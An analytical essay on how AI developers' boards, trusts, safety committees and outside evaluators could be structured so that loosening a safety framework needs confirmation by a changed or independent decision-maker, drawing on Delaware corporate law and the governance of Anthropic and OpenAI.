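Boards also change between shareholder meetings, as directors leave and others replace them. A developer could therefore leave shareholders out of the rule and require only that some directors, perhaps two or a majority, have been replaced before the board confirms a loosening. Outsiders could check this easily, because a listed US company normally has to announce within four business days that a director has left or that the board has appointed a new one. But the rule would count new directors no matter who chose them.

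### Four ways a seat changes hands

Under Delaware law, control over a seat depends on how it changes hands.

| How the seat changes | Who usually controls it | How a proposer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Election at the annual meeting | Shareholders vote, mostly on candidates the board has nominated | Leave a dissenter off the list |
| Filling a vacancy | The remaining directors | Encourage a dissenter to retire early and back a friendlier successor |
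| Removal | Holders of a majority of the votes, usually without giving a reason | Dismiss a dissenter at any time, if the proposer controls the votes |
| Adding seats | Usually the board, within any limit in the charter | Create seats and fill them with allies |

Directors cannot remove one another, which gives a dissenter some security at a company with scattered shareholders but much less at a controlled company.

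A chief executive seldom holds these powers alone but can influence the committee that nominates directors. Stock-exchange rules generally require independent directors to run that committee, though controlled companies can opt out. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

Adding seats is the easiest way to satisfy a badly written rule. Suppose a board of eight approves a loosening 5–3, and the rule requires a third of the directors to be new at the second vote. The board adds four seats and fills them with people who support the plan. A third of the twelve directors are now new, and the loosening passes 9–3 even though none of the original directors has changed their mind. If the rule required a majority of new directors, the same board would have to add nine seats, more than it started with. That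 would be conspicuous, and some charters cap the size of the board.

Delaware's courts have sometimes stopped boards from adding seats. In 1988 an investor called Blasius tried to expand the seven-member board of Atlas, a mining company, to fifteen and fill the eight new seats. Atlas's directors quickly added and filled two seats, which left Blasius only six to win. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, undid the appointments because the directors had acted to stop shareholders from electing a majority. Directors who add seats to pass a looser safety policy would not be interfering with an election, so the same argument might not help anyone who objected.

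A rule that fixed the number of seats between the two votes would prevent this, but it would not stop a dissenter from retiring early. If one of the three opponents on a board of eight leaves and the other members replace them with a supporter, the 5–3 vote becomes 6–2, and the company can truthfully report that its board has changed.

### How long a new majority takes

Companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, have about eleven board members on average. Spencer Stuart, a recruitment firm that counts their board appointments every year, found fewer than 400 new independent directors in 2025, or less than one per board.

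An eleven-member board that replaces one director a year takes six years to gain a new majority. If a loosening had to wait for that majority, one proposed in September 2023, when the first safety framework appeared, could not take effect until 2029. A company under that rule could hardly loosen its policy at all, even to drop a test that no longer worked.

Requiring fewer new directors shortens the wait but weakens the check. One new director can reverse a 6–5 vote. Reversing an 8–3 vote takes three new directors, which means waiting three years, and they can do so only if all three directors they replaced had supported the change and all three newcomers oppose it.

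AI developers' boards can change faster than this. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, and Jay Kreps left it in May. Both changes came between the RSP versions that took effect on 24 February and 8 July. A rule requiring one new director would have allowed a confirming vote in June, although there is no public sign that either change was related to the policy.

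### Having to win two elections

Some companies use a staggered board to slow changes in its membership. The board is split into groups, usually three, and only one group stands for election each year. On a board of nine, a challenger who wins every contest has three seats after the first election and six after the second, so taking control requires winning two elections about a year apart. Shareholders of such a company can normally remove directors early only for serious misconduct or a similar cause.

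Companies used this arrangement mainly to resist hostile takeovers, together with a "poison pill". A pill lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set level, often 15%, which makes the takeover prohibitively expensive. The board can cancel the pill, so a determined bidder tries to elect directors who will do so.

*The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) studied hostile bids for US companies from 1996 to 2000. It separated "effective" staggered boards from those a bidder could get around, for example by adding seats or removing directors without cause. The table gives its estimates for an average target.

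| What happened to the target | No effective staggered board | Effective staggered board |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed independent | 34% | 61% |
| Sold to the first bidder | 34% | 14% |
| Sold to another buyer | 32% | 25% |

Bebchuk and his co-authors found no bidder in their data that took control by winning board elections against an effective staggered board. They estimated that these boards cut target shareholders' returns by 8–10%, because companies that stayed independent did worse than if they had accepted the bid, and higher offers for other targets did not make up for the loss. Among companies in general, Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017) found no evidence that adopting a staggered board lowered a company's value, and some sign that it helped companies that depend on innovation. Both findings can be true, since few companies ever receive a hostile bid.

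In the takeover fight over Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, the challenger won the first election. Air Products, a larger rival, made a public offer of $60 a share in February 2010. That September, Airgas's shareholders elected all three Air Products nominees to the nine-member staggered board. Peter McCausland, Airgas's founder and chief executive, lost his seat, but the board added a tenth seat and appointed him to it.

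The new directors, whom Air Products had nominated, asked for independent financial advice and then agreed with the rest of the board that Air Products' final offer of $70 was too low. In February 2011 the Court of Chancery let Airgas keep its pill. Chancellor William Chandler thought the pill had already served its purpose, since shareholders had had plenty of time and information, but he concluded that precedent bound him to accept a board's honest and reasonable judgement about the price. Air Products could still have tried to win a second election later that year, but it withdrew.

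The newcomers may well have been right, as another company agreed in 2015 to buy Airgas for $143 a share. But Air Products, an outsider, had picked three people because it expected them to disagree with the board, and all three joined the majority within months. Air Products must have thought that q, the chance that a newcomer opposes the existing majority, was close to one, and it turned out to be zero. Directors picked to resist a loosening could also join the majority once management has shown them the competitive position and the test results.

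Requiring two elections to replace a majority of the board mostly protects the sitting directors. A staggered board would give them a year or more to resist a buyer who wanted to take over a careful developer and scrap its safety framework, but it would also protect directors who were loosening the framework from anyone trying to reverse the change. Sweden's rule protects the text of the constitution, whoever is in office, because the parliaments before and after an election must both approve an amendment.

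### Anthropic's trust as the selector

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors through Class T shares, which have no economic rights and no vote on general matters. These Class T directors make up a majority of the "authorized" seats, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). This limits the scope for adding friendly directors. An eighth seat would have to go to the Trust, because four of eight is not a majority. If two seats were added, the Trust would get at least one.

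*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes how the arrangement began in 2023. The three helped design it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so their account is sympathetic. The Trust's power to choose directors grew in stages, from one of five to two and then three. The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain important board decisions and can ask the company for any information they reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

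Suppose the three directors the trustees do not choose all favour a loosening. It then needs only one more vote, so the Trust can stop it only if all four of the directors it chose vote no. If each has an 80% chance of doing so and they decide independently, the loosening has a 41% chance of failing. The trustees' odds improve if they choose people who share their objection, but management needs to persuade only one of them to win the vote, and at Airgas it persuaded three.

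The trustees would also have to take the initiative, whereas in Sweden the election takes place whether or not anybody objects to the amendment. If Anthropic's board unanimously approved a loosening that the trustees disliked, they would have to persuade or replace every director they had chosen. Most people would hesitate to do that over a policy document. According to NDTV Profit, the trustees also have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

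A better rule would require the trustees to elect directors again between the two votes. In Sweden, a Riksdag whose members had all won re-election could still confirm an amendment, because voters only need to have had the chance to replace them while the proposal was public. Anthropic could copy this by publishing a proposed loosening and delaying the second vote until the Trust has next elected its directors. The second vote could go ahead even if the trustees re-elected all four, and they could decline to re-elect someone without having to dismiss them.

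It then matters who chooses the trustees. Anthropic chose the first five. Under the 2023 terms, trustees serve for one year, and the sitting trustees appoint their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Company leaders who propose loosening the policy therefore have a say, but no veto, in who joins the body that could replace the directors.

The Trust's membership changed a good deal in 2026. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, two of the original five trustees, left. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January, and Anthropic later announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, followed in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.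 The other two trustees are Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust, and is the only one left of the five the company originally chose.

A majority of the Trust changed within ten months, whereas a typical large company's board would take about six years to change that much. The trustees chose the newcomers themselves, so the process was closer to a parliament filling its own vacancies than to an election. The turnover may also have changed the Trust's priorities. Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority, whereas Bernanke and Cuéllar are better known for running large public institutions. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.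 Trustees focused on good governance might insist that a loosening follow the proper procedure and then let it through.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the majority required was to rise over time. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects the stockholders. Critics saw it as a serious weakness. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch complained that the company had not published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) described an investor supermajority as Anthropic's "kill switch".

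The stock-market listing changed how these powers are divided. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts of the prospectus, found that the first draft had no special founders' share and left control with the Trust. A later draft added the share. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

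Employees would probably take part in an override by voting their Class E shares. If Mowshowitz is right, the limited matters those shareholders can vote on must include some change to the Trust's powers or its directors. Anyone relying on the Trust as a selector would need to know the exact majority of Class E votes required and whether the trustees get any notice before the vote. An override that founders and staff could complete in a week would leave the trustees much weaker than one that took six months and a public announcement. This would be true even if nobody ever used it, because trustees who expect to be overridden may avoid opposing the founders and staff at all.

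This balance changes again if the founders leave. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that when their special share expires, the Class E shares also disappear, without payment. The override would presumably end too. According to Libnanews, the Trust keeps its right to appoint the board's majority if its Class T share is still in place. The Trust would then be harder to overrule than at any time since its creation.

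At that point the board would also become staggered, which could slow the trustees down. The Trust's four directors might be split two, one and one among the board's three groups. This makes little difference if the charter lets the trustees remove their directors whenever they like. But if removal requires a cause, which is Delaware's normal rule for staggered boards, the trustees could need more than one election, over nearly three years, to replace all four.

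### OpenAI's Foundation and November 2023

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than the Trust has over Anthropic, because it can appoint and remove every company director. But when this structure began in October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. To replace the company's directors over a loosening, the Foundation's board would have had to remove its own members from the company's board. The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors, so no outside body has a say in who serves on either board.

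The structure may also change. Fortune quotes one observer who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the state attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if it got in the way of a stock-market listing.

Before that restructuring, OpenAI's board could and did act against its chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom owned valuable equity, pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley resigned, and Ilya Sutskever, who had changed sides during the week, lost his seat too. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary,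 joined D'Angelo on the board.

Two-thirds of the new board had joined within the past week, so any rule that counts newcomers would treat this as a thorough change of decision-makers. But the newcomers joined to settle the dispute, after negotiations in which Altman's side had a strong position. Nobody who objected to his return was likely to get a seat. TIME wrote that the new board seemed better suited to a fast-growing company than to a research lab worried about the dangers of its work.

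OpenAI reported in March 2024 that an outside law firm's review had traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since described concerns about how Altman informed the board on safety matters, so the parties still disagree about the causes, but the dispute was not over a safety framework. The episode is better evidence about how directors are replaced than about how their replacements would vote on safety. It shows that a dispute can lead to the board's replacement, and that people with money and jobs at stake can decide which side the new directors are on.

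A two-vote rule would have given some protection here. If the old board had refused a loosening, the new one would have had to hold its own first vote and then wait for the board to change again. If the rule only required new members, though, that wait would have been short. In March 2024 Altman regained his seat and three other people joined, making a board of seven. A loosening that the three-member board had approved in December could have gone to a confirming vote in March before four directors who had not voted on it the first time, all chosen by the three who had.

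The staff's role matters for Anthropic too. At OpenAI, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. If founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's trustees, employees could have the deciding votes in a dispute over loosening the safety policy. They might side with the trustees, because they joined a company that advertises its concern about safety. They might also see the trustees as strangers endangering the company, and many of them own shares that would be losing value during the dispute.

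After OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. The investors and clients wanted assurance that a group of mission-minded directors could not upset the business overnight. But a selector needs something close to that power to stop a profitable loosening of the safety policy.

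### Keeping the decision with the old directors

One response to hostile newcomers is to deny them the decision. In the 1990s some companies added continuing-director clauses to their poison-pill takeover defenses. Under the strictest version, the "dead hand" pill, only directors who were in office when the company adopted the pill, or successors they had approved, could cancel it. A bidder could win every seat on the board and its directors still could not cancel the pill.

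Toll Brothers, a house-builder, adopted one of these in 1997, and a shareholder sued. In *Carmody v. Toll Brothers* (1998) the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the case. Delaware law lets a company give some directors more power than others only if its charter says so, and Toll Brothers' board had done this without changing the charter. The court also thought the clause could deter shareholders from voting for a challenger, since the challenger's directors would be unable to do what they were elected to do.

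Quickturn, which made equipment for testing chip designs, tried a milder form during a takeover bid by Mentor Graphics in 1998. For its first six months, a newly elected majority could not cancel Quickturn's pill to help a buyer that had backed its election. The Delaware Supreme Court struck this down as well. The law gives every board full authority to run the company, and the old directors could not limit their successors' authority, even for six months, without a provision in the charter.

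Less absolute versions have survived in some loan agreements, which let lenders demand early repayment if the continuing directors lose their majority. Delaware judges have allowed these clauses where the existing directors can approve a challenger's candidates for the purposes of the loan. In a 2013 case about SandRidge, an oil and gas company, the court held that directors should give that approval unless the candidates posed a real danger to the company or its lenders, so directors cannot withhold it simply to stay in office.

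A board resolution that barred the next board from loosening the safety policy for a year would look much like the clause the court rejected in Quickturn, although a safety policy is less central to shareholders' interests than the sale of the company. A court might therefore reject the resolution too. A board could also repeal its own resolution. Putting the waiting period in the charter deals with both problems, since the charter can limit directors' authority and directors cannot amend it alone.

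Reserving the decision for continuing directors would also be the wrong protection in most cases. It would stop a proposer from gaining votes by adding friendly directors, but if the old directors want the loosening, it would leave the decision entirely to them. It would also fail when they leave. If a clause had reserved a decision for the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, D'Angelo would have been the only one left to make it within five days.

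A charter could instead give a separate vote to the directors the outside selector has chosen. At Anthropic, the second vote might require a majority of the whole board and a majority of the four Class T directors, after the Trust has had its chance to re-elect or replace them. The three other directors and one Class T director could then no longer confirm a loosening. At least three Class T directors would have to agree, so two could block it, whereas under an ordinary majority all four would have to object if the other three directors were in favor.

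## Reconfirmation by a changed safety committee

A board committee already gives some of the directors something close to a separate vote. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a committee of directors that oversees safety, and a rule could require that committee to confirm a loosening after some of its members have changed. Committee members can spend longer on the details than a full board can, and a developer can pick them for their knowledge of the risks. But the board that approved the loosening usually picks the committee's members.

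### How a board makes and unmakes a committee

Under Delaware law, a board can pass a resolution creating a committee of one or more directors. The resolution can give the committee almost all of the board's power to run the company. There are a few exceptions, such as changing the bylaws or recommending a merger to the shareholders, but changing a safety framework is not one of them. A board could therefore leave that decision entirely to two or three of its members.

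The board can quickly take back power it has given to a safety committee. Unless the charter, the bylaws or a contract prevents it, a majority of the directors can dissolve the committee, enlarge it or remove a member who disagrees with them. Shareholders have no vote on this. A listed company must promptly announce that a director has left the board, but it generally doesn't have to announce that a sitting director has left a committee.

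This makes it easy to stage a change of membership. Suppose a board of seven approves a loosening 5–2, and the two opponents form the safety committee. The next day, the majority could replace them with two of the five supporters. Every member of the committee would be new, and the two would confirm a loosening they had already approved as board members.

A drafter could count only members who joined the board after the first vote, but the same majority can often appoint those members too. In a Delaware case from the 1970s, a shareholder sued the directors of Zapata, an oil-drilling company, over their stock options. Several of the directors left, and those who remained appointed two outsiders to the board and asked them, as a committee, to decide whether the company should drop the case. The two recommended dropping it. In 1981 the Delaware Supreme Court worried that people might go easy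 on the colleagues who had appointed them, and it allowed judges to apply their own judgement to such recommendations.

Oracle set up a similar committee of two Stanford professors who had joined the board after the events in dispute. One of the directors they were investigating also taught at Stanford, and others had given money to the university or considered doing so. The Court of Chancery ruled in 2003 that the committee had not shown it was independent. Both committees had only new directors, but the judges still wanted to know how those directors were connected to the people they were judging.

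### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its four members were Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to review his own company's safeguards. Fortune (2024) expected critics to question his role. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June.

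The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes, and the board then reorganised it. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman and Taylor were no longer on it. The committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. These were improvements, but the board made them on its own and could have reversed them the same way.

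The October 2025 agreements made some of this harder to undo. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring on conditions that included keeping the committee at the Foundation rather than moving it to the operating company. Its chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all the company board's meetings. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. In these decisions, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar commitments.

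California also required a contract between the company and the Foundation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This deals with part of the problem, because the company's board can't withdraw a right it has signed away. But the Foundation's board, which largely overlaps with the company's, still controls the committee's membership. The California agreement sets no terms for members and no limits on removing them. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before a material change to the committee's authority, but replacing a member probably doesn't count as one.

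Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, welcomed this but found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, and it is unclear whether, before the Hugging Face breach, anyone had told them about OpenAI's earlier containment failures.

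The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems aligned with human interests, and led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He seems much more likely than an average director to object to a weaker safety policy, so a board that fills its own committee doesn't always choose people likely to agree with it. Outside pressure may have contributed to his appointment, since the attorneys general had given the Foundation until late October to have a second director with no seat on the company's board. If the four members from 2024 all still serve, Christiano is the fifth, and the three who are also company directors can outvote him and Kolter.

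The Foundation also owns a share of the company worth close to $200 billion, and it will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that this reward encourages speed and could bias the committee's decisions on releases.

### Does the committee vote on the framework?

No public document gives the committee a vote on changes to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI came closest in September 2024, when it promised an integrated safety framework that the committee would approve. The version it published in April 2025 instead leaves changes to the chief executive or a designee and lets the committee review decisions afterwards. The approval right in the 2025 contract might cover changes to the framework, because rewriting a safety policy looks like an action on safety. But OpenAI has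 published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

OpenAI's latest account of its safety reviews, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use inside the company and then to release. Staff may take these decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, and the safety committee oversees them. This account, too, leaves open who approves the rules for making those decisions.

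A committee that can halt any release could still limit the damage from a looser framework by insisting on the old safeguards for each new model. But it would have to do so every time, after the company had spent heavily on the model and could point to a policy that allowed the release, whereas it could refuse the policy change in a single vote.

OpenAI could add such a vote in the rewrite of its safety rules that it announced in August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%. If the new framework requires that monitoring, dropping the requirement later would save a great deal of money. It would be better to decide who can refuse that change before anyone proposes it.

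### A committee of two

When Anthropic filed to go public, its safety and risk committee had two members. According to KSL, they were Vas Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the full board decides on changes to the policy, and the committee has no separate vote.

If Anthropic did give the committee a reconfirmation vote, the result could depend on how a tie is treated. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of a committee's members must attend a meeting and a majority of those present must agree, so both members of a two-person committee have to attend and vote yes. Suppose both supported a loosening, and then one left and the replacement opposed it. The 1–1 vote would defeat the loosening if it needed the committee's approval, but not if it took effect unless the committee rejected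 it.

The table shows how much this matters. Here q is the chance that a newcomer opposes the loosening. The figures assume that both original members supported it and would continue to support it if they stayed, and that newcomers decide independently.

| Rule | Members replaced | Blocked if q = 0.1 | Blocked if q = 0.5 | Blocked if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails unless the committee approves | 1 | 10% | 50% | 80% |
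| Fails unless the committee approves | 2 | 19% | 75% | 96% |
| Passes unless the committee rejects | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passes unless the committee rejects | 2 | 1% | 25% | 64% |

Under the first rule, a committee of two is a strong check because one sceptic can stop the change, which also makes it tempting to get around. The board could add a third member who supports the loosening, turning a 1–1 tie into a 2–1 approval. Delaware also lets a company's bylaws allow the members at a meeting to choose another director to replace an absent colleague. On a committee of two, a supporter could then pick the substitute for a sceptic who was ill that day. A rule that relies on such a small committee has to fix the committee's size and exclude substitutes.

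### The committee in the White House accord

More developers may soon have a committee of this kind. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump on controlling the risks of advanced AI. Under the accord, according to the National Law Review, each company should designate an independent committee of its board to oversee reports from internal and external auditors and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. The accord is voluntary and doesn't cover how the committee should work or what it must do about a serious finding.

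The accord gives the committee no role in changing a safety framework. The auditors are to check whether a company's controls work as intended. If a developer dropped a test from its framework and then stopped running it, an auditor could correctly report that the controls were working as intended, and the committee would have no problem to fix. The committee could become a useful second decision-maker, but only if the company gave it a vote on such changes.

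### What would make a committee a second decider

A committee's second vote means little without several protections. Fixed, overlapping terms would stop a proposer from replacing all the members at once. If five members served five-year terms and one term ended each year, a chief executive who wanted a new majority would have to wait at least two years. Committee members must be directors, so their board seats need protection for the full term too. Otherwise, the company could end a committee term early by removing the director or not renominating them.

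Overlapping terms bring in only one newcomer a year, so a committee that had approved a loosening 5–0 would almost certainly confirm it a year later. The simplest solution is to keep committee members out of the first vote. At Anthropic, the two committee members could abstain when the board first considered a loosening, and the other five directors would decide whether to send it to the committee. At OpenAI, the chief executive already makes the first decision. Neither company would then need to wait for its committee's membership to change, because no member would have voted on the loosening before.

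The full board shouldn't choose the committee either. Anthropic could let the Long-Term Benefit Trust pick the members from the directors it elects. OpenAI has no comparable body, and the attorneys general are its nearest equivalent to an outside check on the committee's membership. The Delaware agreement requires advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which might cover the removal of the chair. Extending California's notice requirement to every change of members would give both offices time to object. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, which shows that the state will go to court, although by then the harm had happened.

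While a proposal to loosen the policy is pending, nobody should be able to remove members, add seats or dissolve the committee. A ban on removals can't stop resignations under pressure, like those at OpenAI in November 2023. Requiring approval from a majority of all seats would reduce the incentive to force someone out, because an empty seat would have the same effect as a vote against the change.

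The committee also needs the power to refuse. In 2004 Grupo México proposed that Southern Peru, a mining company it controlled, buy another mining business that Grupo México owned for about $3 billion in shares. Southern Peru's board formed a committee to "evaluate" the deal. Its members hired advisers and negotiated for months, but they looked for ways to justify roughly the price Grupo México had asked for and didn't seriously consider walking away. The Court of Chancery decided in 2011 that Southern Peru had paid far too much, and Grupo México had to pay it more than $2 billion in damages and interest. A safety committee that can only review a loosening might also look for ways to make it acceptable.

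US law lets the audit committee of a listed company hire its own advisers at the company's expense. A safety committee with the same right could pay someone to check management's claim that a test was obsolete, instead of relying on a briefing from the people who wanted to drop it.

### Handing the decision to people without a conflict

Company law has a faster way to deal with conflicts of interest than waiting for an election. Directors with a conflict hand the decision to colleagues or shareholders without one. If a company wants to buy land from its chief executive, for example, the other directors can approve the purchase the same week.

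Delaware rewrote its rules on conflicted board decisions in March 2025. Such a decision is now largely safe from legal challenge if the disinterested directors know the important facts and a majority of them approve it in good faith. If most of the board has a conflict, the decision must go through a committee of at least two directors, each of whom the board has found to be disinterested. A majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders can also protect it. Without either approval, the directors may have to prove in court that the decision was fair.

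The change matters most for deals with a controlling shareholder. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that such a deal needed approval from both an independent committee and the other shareholders to get the most lenient court review. Since the 2025 amendments, either is enough unless the controller is buying out everyone else. If the company relies on a committee, the board must have given it the power to negotiate and reject the deal.

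These rules would rarely apply to a safety framework, because Delaware defines a conflict narrowly. A benefit that all shareholders receive doesn't count, so a director whose shares would rise in value after a loosening is still disinterested. Under the law on public benefit corporations, the legal form of both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, owning shares doesn't by itself create a conflict when directors weigh profit against the public interest. But this ordinary financial interest is why a second decider is needed when a developer loosens its safety policy.

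Delaware law also gives little weight to who chose the directors. Under the 2025 rules, being nominated by someone with an interest in a decision is not by itself evidence that a director has an interest in it. At a listed company, the law presumes that directors who count as independent under stock-exchange rules are disinterested, and a challenger needs substantial, specific facts to prove otherwise. This means companies don't have to defend every board appointment in court, but a director can pass the legal test and still share the views of the chief executive who recommended them.

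A developer could borrow the method but write a stricter definition, such as one that excludes anyone who works for the company, owns its shares or runs one of its important customers. This might leave few people to decide. Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both of OpenAI's boards in 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and argues that most directors on the two boards have business ties that could affect their judgement.

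One clear advantage of this method over an intervening event is that it removes the interested people from the decision immediately. A developer whose test had stopped working could drop the test within days. Anthropic, for example, would not have to wait for the Trust's next election of directors.

Swedish voters know about an amendment when they choose the people who will decide on it. When a board sets up a special committee, the board makes that choice instead, and because it knows the proposal, it can pick members who seem likely to approve. A permanent committee chosen before the proposal existed reduces this risk, but people outside the company still can't vote its members out over the proposal.

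Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake, would meet a strict test better than any committee of its directors. They could vote on a loosening as soon as the board had approved it, instead of only being consulted.

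## A fresh external review

Anthropic's trustees could vote against loosening the safety policy without losing money, but they might struggle to judge whether the change was dangerous. An economist or a former judge can't easily check a claim that a test for bioweapons knowledge has stopped working, but specialist evaluators can. A rule could require them to review the proposal between the first and second votes. Whether they would share in the decision depends on what happens if they object.

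### Advice, a certificate or a veto

A reviewer can examine the loosening and publish an opinion to inform the second voters, after which the board votes as it likes. It can certify that the change meets a condition in the rule, for example that a replacement test catches at least as many dangerous models as the old test. Or it can hold a veto and refuse the change on its own judgement.

A reviewer with a veto is a decider. A certifier is one only if the change can't proceed without the certificate, and its influence then depends on what it has to certify. Comparing two sets of test results leaves little room for judgement, while certifying that new safeguards are "adequate" leaves so much that the certificate is nearly a veto.

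Delaware law lets a charter provision depend on outside facts, including a determination by a particular person or body. A developer could therefore put the certificate requirement in its charter, where the directors alone could not remove it. A contract with the reviewer would be weaker, because the two parties could agree to end it.

A reviewer that only gives advice can still affect the result. If a critical review raised each supporter's chance of switching from 10% to 30%, a board with the same members that had approved a loosening 5–2 would reject it in a second vote 47% of the time instead of 8%. After a 7–0 vote, the chance of rejection would be only 13%, though it would be higher if the review moved several directors together. A favourable review makes rejection less likely and gives directors something to point to if the change goes wrong.

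In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Part of Anthropic's case rested on a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. But under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the last word on whether a risk assessment is adequate, so METR's criticism could embarrass them but not overrule them.

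### Who controls the reviewers now

Anthropic and OpenAI have several arrangements with outside reviewers. The table shows who controls each one. "Not public" means the parties have not disclosed or have not settled the terms.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, review of Risk Reports | Anthropic, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval | Not public | Nearly the whole report | Not public |
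| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Not public | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Not public |
| Accenture's Faculty inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI's four pilot assessments | OpenAI | Not public | Whatever each agreement covers | At least two are for fixed periods |
| White House accord | The company | Not public | Not public | Not public |

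The first arrangement gives the Trust the most influence. Since version 3.2 of the RSP took effect on 29 April 2026, the trustees have been able to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewer. Even if the trustees don't ask, the policy requires a review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the conclusions. The reviewing organisation and the people doing the work may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewer's income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

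Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The directors could therefore act before the review arrives. The company intends to work toward finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and it may require this later.

None of this covers a change to the RSP itself. The trustees could partly make up for that by requesting a review of the part of each Risk Report that must describe noteworthy changes in safety practices since the last one. But the reports come out every three to six months, so the reviewer would often be examining a change that had already taken effect.

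Anthropic also writes the report, so it largely decides what the reviewer learns. GovAI similarly noted that, after the policy's February rewrite, the new reports still rely largely on what the company discloses about itself. "Embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company, can look for themselves. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that on 12 September Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI.

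METR was the first evaluator to receive employee-level access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, explains the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

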